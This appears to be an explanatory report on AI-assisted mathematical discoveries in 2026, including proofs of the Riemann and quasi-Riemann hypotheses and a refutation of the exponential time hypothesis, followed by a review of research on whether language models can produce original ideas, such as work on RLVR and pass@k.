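| October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on prime numbers | True |
| October | Exponential time hypothesis, on hard computing problems | False |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, on prime numbers | True |
| December | Invariant subspace problem, on infinite-dimensional spaces | The answer is no |

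The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain common kind maps some smaller part of its space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Claude built an operator that doesn't, in a proof of only five pages.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems among them, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 230 problems, which is 6% of those the model tried. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

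For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. This matters for originality because a long search can find a single case that breaks a rule by chance, while a general proof needs an argument that covers every case. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a person who had found one of the proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

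An important result doesn't have to contain a new idea, though, and mathematicians have judged the ideas in the best-known results quite differently.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number x. How far off the prediction can be depends on which inputs make the Riemann zeta function equal zero. These inputs, called zeros, are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. All the zeros that matter here have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2, which would keep the error close to the square root of x.

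Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing strip at the edge of this range. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). About 1.8 × 10^22 of the numbers up to 10^24 are prime, and the new bound allows an error of around 10^21, or 5% of that count. The full hypothesis would allow only about 10^12. But any fixed gap is enough for many purposes. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result.

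Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but the AI proof used none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who pioneered some of the proof's techniques with Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In their entry on the proof's originality, Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The proof's paper does contain a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but its main contribution is presented as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

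These verdicts are compatible with the proof being original. Its ingredients were old, but specialists who knew them well had not found the combination. The number theorist Frank Calegari described the result as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof also makes a useful connection between known facts, which Dwarkesh Patel had complained that models never did.

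### The exponential time hypothesis

Few number theorists doubted the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was new in a different way, because it overturned an assumption that many other results in computer science relied on.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false values. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying combinations. More precisely, they proposed that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

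OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time is, leaving out constants and smaller factors,

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The quantity that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables and is still 0.66 for 2^100 variables, which is more than any computer could store. The discovery's value is therefore theoretical. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm doesn't help with other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

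Anthropic released its own proof soon after OpenAI's. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a shorter, simplified version of the argument. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, and that OpenAI's model Astra was invaluable for exploring definitions and turning sketches into proofs.

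The existence of an elementary proof suggests that the hypothesis stood for 27 years for some reason other than a lack of advanced tools. Perhaps too few people tried to refute it because they found it so useful. If so, the model may have succeeded partly because it spent effort in an unpromising direction. That helps in research, but it is different from having deeper ideas. A simple proof is also much easier to find once people know that the statement is false. OpenAI has arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third complexity theorist, Ryan Williams, to study the original proof, and they should be able to judge how new its construction is.

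### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest report of a new idea from a model concerns the full Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the property that a polynomial can equal zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric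 function into another, and used each link to imitate multiplicity.

The remaining question was how long to make the chain. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X links, so that the chain grows with the problem. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments.

By his account, he guided the work to the right setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. They were combining two very different ideas from a simpler problem, one of which was itself new. His timeline of advances begins with a method from OpenAI's October release, so the new idea built on earlier discoveries by AI as well as by people.

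Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he is describing a success he shared in. His judgement is still valuable because he knows the argument better than anyone else, but few others can confirm it yet. Williams reports that the proof is too long, too broad and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

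In March, the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's description sounds more like the second. He says the argument contains far more mathematics than he once thought it would need, and he expects others to simplify it massively. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who works without AI, has drafted a separate proof of more than 900 pages, though he says it has many problems and is far from ready.

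### A biological system that others may have found first

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to show even that a discovery is new. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot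 see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

If Anthropic is right about the transcripts and Mestre is right about the finding, two groups found the same system separately. That would be strong evidence that the agents can do a specialist's work, but the agents would not have been first. The value of the discovery is also uncertain, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. A mathematician can check a new proof and search the published literature for an older one, but here the rival work was unpublished, and it will take laboratory experiments to establish whether the system is useful.

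### Whether a proof has to give understanding

About a century ago, David Hilbert formally defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A Lean proof meets this definition exactly, whether or not anyone understands the argument.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, think a proof should be both logical, so that a machine can check it, and intelligible, so that it shows people what makes the theorem true (*After Math*, 2026). In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to "42", the computer's answer to life, the universe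 and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The result came with a written manuscript as well as the Lean code, but they doubt that it gives mathematicians the understanding they wanted.

They admit that an intelligible argument without a complete proof also causes trouble, because other people cannot safely build on it. They accept that AI might one day supply proofs that people can follow, but say that mathematicians would still have new concepts to invent and new questions to ask. After the November announcement, De Toffoli and Duede applied the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Tristan Buckmaster, who has worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with Alpöge, took a similar view at a panel discussion, saying, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians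 consider the future*).

Other mathematicians have gained that understanding from AI proofs surprisingly quickly. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be real zeros, very close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function, and they would seriously disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to rule them out.

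Within weeks, Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a reformulation of the proof through conversations with Astra. Tao called it "particularly elegant", and Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, then used AI models to rework Green's version into a three-page proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he wanted to use simpler, more classical tools, and the short length was a side effect. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks the model questions when he gets stuck.

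This counts against the view that AI proofs contain nothing for people to understand. If Green's modest account is accurate, a model supplied the idea behind an elegant, human-readable proof. But Green had to know which questions to ask and which answer was worth keeping, and an amateur with the same model would probably not have found the same proof.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician who studies sphere packing, writes that AI solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas" but are often cryptic, messy and full of unnecessary calculations. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. This is almost the reverse of the everyday complaint about chatbots, that their answers are easy to read but contain little that is new.

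De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore mostly about insight. It doesn't show that the results lack originality, because a proof can be new and valuable before anyone understands it well. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, so that each result is eventually "given its right proof rather than its first proof". On that view, there is still work to do after a model produces a first proof, and the Siegel case suggests that the same models can help with it.

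### What these results had that a chat reply lacks

The model made these discoveries under conditions very unlike an ordinary chat. It had an exact goal, and a computer could check whether a proof reached it. When a manager asks a chatbot whether to automate a factory, no program can check the recommendation.

The search was also much longer than in an ordinary chat, where a user usually waits a few seconds or minutes. Leech and colleagues report that an average October result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI's most expensive chat subscription provides, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. The quasi-Riemann proof came from a different procedure and probably took far more computing. Chu reports that companies have set thousands of agents to work at once on some problems.

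Making many attempts at a problem helps more when the results can be checked. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and a proof checker can find it. The gain is smaller in practice because models repeat themselves. A manager with 5,000 recommendations about automation would be no better off than with one, unless someone could tell which were good.

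Mathematicians had also chosen the problems, stating each question precisely and judging it worth answering. Cohn describes lists of open problems as invitations, with suggestions about where effort is likely to be productive. A specialist also steered the early stages of the Riemann proof. By contrast, a chatbot user typically describes a situation in a few lines and hopes the model will identify the interesting question in it.

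AI systems can sometimes make discoveries without expert guidance during the work. Anthropic says that engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious software flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. But experts can still contribute beforehand, by choosing the problem or training the model, or afterward, by checking the results.

### Why mathematics suits AI, according to Tao

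Tao's opinion of the models has risen quickly. In 2024 he compared working with one to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and by March 2026 he considered them "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026).

Tao thinks mathematics suits AI systems because trying things takes little effort. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he says that there is "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". Mathematicians used to study one problem at a time, but can now try thousands together and study statistically which methods work. Some of those problems are obscure, and few people had time for them. According to OpenAI's summary of a conversation with him in March, models help most with these problems when the answers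 can be reliably checked.

At that time Tao still found models more useful as tireless assistants than as sources of deep original ideas. They could scan known methods, connect a problem to the right literature and report what looked promising, according to another account by OpenAI. He also said that they let him try "crazier things", because he no longer had to spend hours finding out that an idea fails immediately. The quasi-Riemann proof is consistent with this view, since it connected known methods. The Riemann proof may not be, and Tao did not foresee it, having recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

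Checking an idea can take much longer in other sciences. Dwarkesh's *Terence Tao*, an interview about the history of astronomy, gives the example of Copernicus, who put the planets in circular orbits around the sun. His theory was closer to the truth than earlier ones, but a better theory can make worse predictions at first, and the evidence may take decades or longer to favour it. A system that kept only the ideas that scored best immediately would have rejected his.

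### Where discovery has sped up

If easy checking were all that mattered, AI should have sped up discovery in every field where results are easy to check. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for a faster pace of discovery from about January. It counted all discoveries, whether or not AI had contributed. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

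The change was sharpest for software flaws. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of those. Many of the new flaws may matter little. Twelve of the 15 cURL flaws that METR could link to AI were low-severity, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the total. But attacks often come months or years after a disclosure, so the number of exploited flaws could still rise.

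Discovery in mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more good ideas. METR got better evidence from five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. By August, AI had helped to solve two of these problems and half of a third. The survey came before the October release, so its cautious conclusion about mathematics is already out of date.

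METR saw no clear change in the overall pace of optimisation (making a known process faster or more efficient). It followed seven long-running efforts, including chess software, data compression and contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed to two of them and set the latest recognised record in one, cutting a training time by about 23%.

This is a problem for any explanation based only on checking, because a new optimisation is easy to check by running the program and timing it. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for software flaws, that models may find some kinds of search harder than others, or that AI companies may keep their best optimisations secret. There may also be fewer optimisations left to find. The best known bound on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, after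 falling by more than 0.4 between 1969 and 1990. Large programs, by contrast, contain many flaws that nobody has looked for carefully.

### How selection affects the record

Failures usually don't make the news, so a list of discoveries exaggerates how often AI systems make them. The October release is unusual because the number of problems tried is known. The model produced a result on about 9% of them, while OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45% for another set. The difference is probably due as much to the choice of problems as to the model. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to know how much guidance the model needed for the others.

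Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis shows it was not just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as the test. Before November, a critic could reasonably have suspected that it was. Expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a million-dollar reward, would be solved by the end of the year.

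Naming the problem in advance removes one kind of selection, but another remains because every mathematical result in the list answers a question that somebody had already stated exactly and that a proof could settle. Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is no comparable list of hard questions about weddings, factories or migrating birds, with experts ready to say which answers were original. The record of 2026 is therefore strong evidence about what AI can discover in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the advice it gives.

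## Arguments that language models lack something experts have

AI systems have proved famous conjectures, so any argument that implies language models never produce anything new is wrong. Models could still lack something that experts rely on in fields where proof can't settle questions. Critics have suggested several possible causes, including the way models learn and their lack of bodies, and researchers can test the consequences of most of these suggestions.

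### Likely text and likely ideas

The oldest argument is that a system trained to predict what people usually write will produce the ideas people usually have. Hua and Raley (2026) make this case in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, though they accept that a model also learns rare text, but only "faintly". They mainly object that training can measure how improbable a sentence is, but not whether it is a mistake or an invention. In 2019 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote a news story about four-horned unicorns in the Andes. Hua and Raley argue that developers now treat inventions like this and false citations as the same fault.

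They also point out that preference training penalizes a chatbot far less for losing an unusual idea than for taking up one that its reference model hardly ever gave. The penalty depends on the KL divergence between the chatbot and the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, raising it to 10% makes the divergence about 1.06. Dropping an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time makes it only about 0.01.

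Models found the proofs of 2026, which they could not have done if they could produce only likely ideas. A model can produce a line of reasoning that appears in no text if it gives each step a reasonable probability. It can also produce a rare idea that it has learned only weakly, if someone asks it often enough. The argument therefore explains why a chatbot's first answer is usually ordinary, but it does not show that all its answers must be.

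The objection about mistakes and inventions is harder to answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can separate wrong steps from surprising correct ones, so developers can reward results that nobody has written down, but it can't measure how interesting a theorem is. For a story or a business plan, developers have only people's preferences or a program that imitates them. The objection is about the lack of a good way to judge new work, and it would apply to any system that learns from scores, even one that wasn't first trained to predict text.

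### Leaps that need a plan

What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers. Whoever makes up this joke has to think of the last word before writing the question. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that models learn this kind of planning poorly when they train on one next token at a time. They designed four tasks simple enough to measure originality exactly:

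- Sibling discovery: name two items and then the "parent" that links them, as "sneakers" links shoes and spies.
- Triangle discovery: name three points in a network that are all connected to each other.
- Circle construction: write a jumbled list of links that someone could rearrange into a closed loop.
- Line construction: do the same for a line with two ends.

For the first two tasks, the prompt doesn't include the network, so the model has to recall it from its training examples. The score for every task is the share of outputs that follow the rules, don't appear in the training data and don't repeat each other.

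In the sibling task, for example, the efficient method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But the training examples list the children first, so the model can predict the parent by looking up which one the two children share. It learns this shortcut quickly and then gets no more practice in choosing a parent in advance. It therefore has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that means learning about 250,000 pairs instead of the 5,000 parent-child links that a model would need if it planned ahead.

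The results fit this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, as well as one at a time. It scored nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks as it did with next-token training alone. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over several passes, also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. When the next-token models failed, they had usually copied their training examples.

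Adding randomness at the start also helped. When the researchers put a string of meaningless characters before each training example and a new string before each request, the models gave varied answers even if the software always chose the most likely token. Tests of Gacha decoding supported this, since models were better at carrying out a random choice than at making one.

These experiments show that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn such leaps, but they don't show that it can't teach them. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data, and they found only a slight gain in diversity when they tried news summaries instead of toy tasks. Their argument also covers only supervised learning. Many current models can write notes before they answer, so a model could write "sneakers" first and build the question around it. That wouldn't help with triangles, circles or lines,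 where every part depends on all the others. Nagarajan and colleagues also doubt that a model can search a very large space efficiently by writing out its thoughts. But the long proofs of 2026 needed a lot of planning, so any weakness is probably more serious in quick replies than in extended work.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

After training a model to predict text, developers can train it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, but doesn't supply what prediction lacks. If they are right, no amount of RLVR would lead a model to an idea that its base model never has.

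Their evidence depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. When k, the number of attempts, is large, the score therefore includes problems the model can solve but rarely does, while the score at k = 1 reflects how reliably it solves them.

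Training can raise a language model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But in 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost always solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

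Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Unlike RLVR, distillation, in which a small model learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, let the small model solve problems its base model couldn't.

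A more recent test supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@k falls. In ordinary RLVR, a model might try each training problem eight times. If it succeeds just once, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it can narrow the range of solutions it uses. The researchers therefore gave most weight to problems the model rarely or never solved.

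| Share of problems solved | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| RLVR weighted towards hard problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The largest gain, ten percentage points on AIME 2025, amounts to only three problems, because the test has 30. Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some of these but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. But 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

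The clearest case of a new ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a small programming language for a puzzle game in which players sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A small Qwen model failed all 128 attempts on one family of puzzles. Ordinary RLVR didn't help, because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set.

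Partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. In a second experiment, more relevant to originality, the researchers trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, such as handling gravity and a moving box, in 60 to 70% of new problems. But it almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics tests that Sun and colleagues built on, gives a similar result for problems that need a new strategy.

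Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how hard the practice problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The first stage of training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised it on longer problems, including some with 15 to 20.

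Reinforcement learning also seems to need some earlier training to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it taught a model to chain several skills together only if the model's earlier training had included some short chains, though other researchers have taught chaining without them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that hard problems did most to extend what a model could solve, but that prolonged practice on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. They suggest that this is why RLVR looks more useful in unfamiliar areas, where the model has less to forget.

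The claim that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities is therefore too strong. Even if it were true, training could still lead to discoveries that the base model would practically never make. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time, even though the base model was already capable of every step. The experiments used small models, so they can't show how much of the 2026 mathematics came about in this way.

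### Learning and thinking between conversations

A researcher can keep a problem in mind for years and solve it while thinking about something else. *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that chatbots can't do this. They don't learn from their work, because their parameters don't change after training, and they don't think when nobody is asking them anything. Gwern compares the inability to learn to amnesia, and doesn't know of anyone who has produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories.

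Gwern's proposed remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

1. Pick two facts or passages at random from a store.
2. Ask a model for connections between them that aren't obvious, such as a contradiction or the same problem in two different fields.
3. Have a second model score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best ideas to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other items.

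The last step lets the loop build complicated ideas from simple pairs. The method relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. Almost all the pairs would be useless, and Gwern guesses that the search could take up to 20 times as much computing as ordinary use. Few users would pay for that much computing to get an occasional insight. Limiting the search to a user's own subject would save money, but it might exclude the most valuable connections.

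The discoveries of 2026 count against the stronger claim that models need background thinking to find anything new, since the models made them while working on definite problems that people had given them. Memory features and long-running agents have also weakened the comparison with amnesia. An agent that works for hours can record failed attempts and partial results and read them later, and a chatbot with a memory feature can carry notes from one conversation into the next. But reading these notes doesn't give the model the better instincts that a person develops through practice.

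Some systems do change the model as it works. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, cites TTT-Discover, which continues to train a model on the problem it is trying to solve. Its developers reported new records on almost every problem they tried, in areas from mathematics to biology. The model learns from experience, but only when its attempts can be scored. TTT-Discover also doesn't supply the other half of what Gwern wanted, because the model still works on a question that somebody chose.

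Outside areas with such a score, the critic is probably the weakest part of the loop. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tried a related process in philosophy. One copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition, for thousands of rounds across 20 concepts. An AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. More rounds made the definitions longer but no more accurate. A daydreaming system with such a lenient critic would fill its store with bad ideas and then build more from them.

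### What experts know from being there

A consultant who advises a factory may have walked around it and talked to the night shift. They may also remember a similar plan that failed at another company and was never written about, and they will lose a client if their advice turns out badly. A chatbot usually starts with a few lines of text. If this difference explains why its advice is generic, giving it the consultant's information should close much of the gap in originality.

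A user could supply much of this knowledge in a fuller prompt by attaching the accounts, the staff survey, the works council minutes and a description of the plan that failed. The Stanford study of research ideas offers some indirect evidence that much of an expert's usual advantage comes from inside knowledge. The experts in the study had little room to use such knowledge, and their ideas had no clear lead over the AI ideas, although the study wasn't designed to test this explanation.

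A prompt can contain only what somebody has noticed and thought worth mentioning. A visiting expert might see that an expensive machine is covered in dust, or that a foreman hesitates before answering a question. The manager who writes the prompt may have stopped noticing the dust. A chatbot can ask questions, but knowing what to ask is part of the expertise. Some skills are also hard to put into words, even for the people who have them.

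Other facts are missing because nobody has collected them yet. Cunningham argues that extra thinking helps more in subjects where a few underlying patterns explain most of what happens, because a model can get far by reasoning about existing data. Where a large number of separate facts matter, it needs new observations. Mathematics needs no observations, which is one reason models could go so far in it. But to learn how many workers would resign rather than work nights, somebody has to ask them. An expert who hasn't asked doesn't know either, so this limits models only when they have no way to find out.

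Having something at stake may make experts more reliable without making them more original. A consultant with a reputation to protect has a reason to check a claim before making it. But that reputation can also make them cautious about giving unusual advice, since few clients dismiss a consultant for recommending what everyone else recommends.

### Fields where no program can check the answer

Perhaps models are original only where developers can train them to be. Cunningham describes a continuum between two types of language model. Knowledge-sharing models learn from human judgement, so they can reach the limits of human expertise but rarely go beyond them. Knowledge-creating models learn from tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs faster. Asking a knowledge-sharing model the same question again adds little, because its first answer is already roughly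 what an expert would say, but it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem with a knowledge-creating model.

This distinction could explain why specialists complain more than other users. A model that has learned everything three specialists know, and nothing else, does better than each of them outside their own subject but only as well within it. A lawyer can learn a great deal from it about medicine but nothing new about law. Cunningham therefore expects people to use such models most for questions outside their own field.

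If the distinction is right, originality should appear first where answers are easy to check. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* also suggests that the move to training against real-world results may be one reason models went from almost no discoveries in early 2025 to many a year later. But METR points out that most science has no single score. Physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge each other's work on its qualities, much as critics judge a book. In those fields, models would have to apply skills they learned on checkable problems.

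The most direct evidence suggests that skills learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) carry over to open-ended requests only to a limited extent. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the kind of reward. Models improved on open-ended requests when a reward model scored their answers, and improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. When a checking program gave the rewards instead, the gains levelled off regardless of the prompts. Skills carried over much better in the other direction, as training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did.

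The experiments used small models that gave single replies without extended reasoning. Programs rated the answers and no people took part, so the results don't show whether an expert would find the answers original. The results still point to a difficulty for developers, because open-ended work seems to need a reward model, and the research on preference training found that reward models can favour familiar and vague answers.

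*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to get around this in writing by training a reward model to recognise expert work. That might remove some of a chatbot's stale habits, as fine-tuning on a single novelist's work did. But such a model rewards resemblance to what experts have already written, so it could easily score an idea that no expert has had below a familiar one in good prose.

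Models are getting better at judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares how well models rate critiques of philosophical positions. Newer and larger models generally did better, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1, for example. The paper also considers whether safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. The rankings gave no sign of this, but they are weak evidence because nobody compared the same model with and without safety training. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways, so the improvement may have little to do with RLVR. Recognising a good objection is easier than thinking of one. When Drucker and Mahowald had models produce their own counterexamples, the human experts rejected many of them.

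For business strategy, the evidence is only indirect. Claude Fable 5, which was very strong in mathematics, also came first among the six models on the EuroExec questions, so general ability probably helps a model give sound advice. But GPT-5, which was also good at mathematics, was among the models that recommended fashionable strategies to every company. A better test would compare one model's advice before and after RLVR, with experts judging its originality without knowing which version wrote it. Training directly on business results would be harder, because they can take years to appear and a company that follows bad advice may still do well if its main competitor goes bankrupt.
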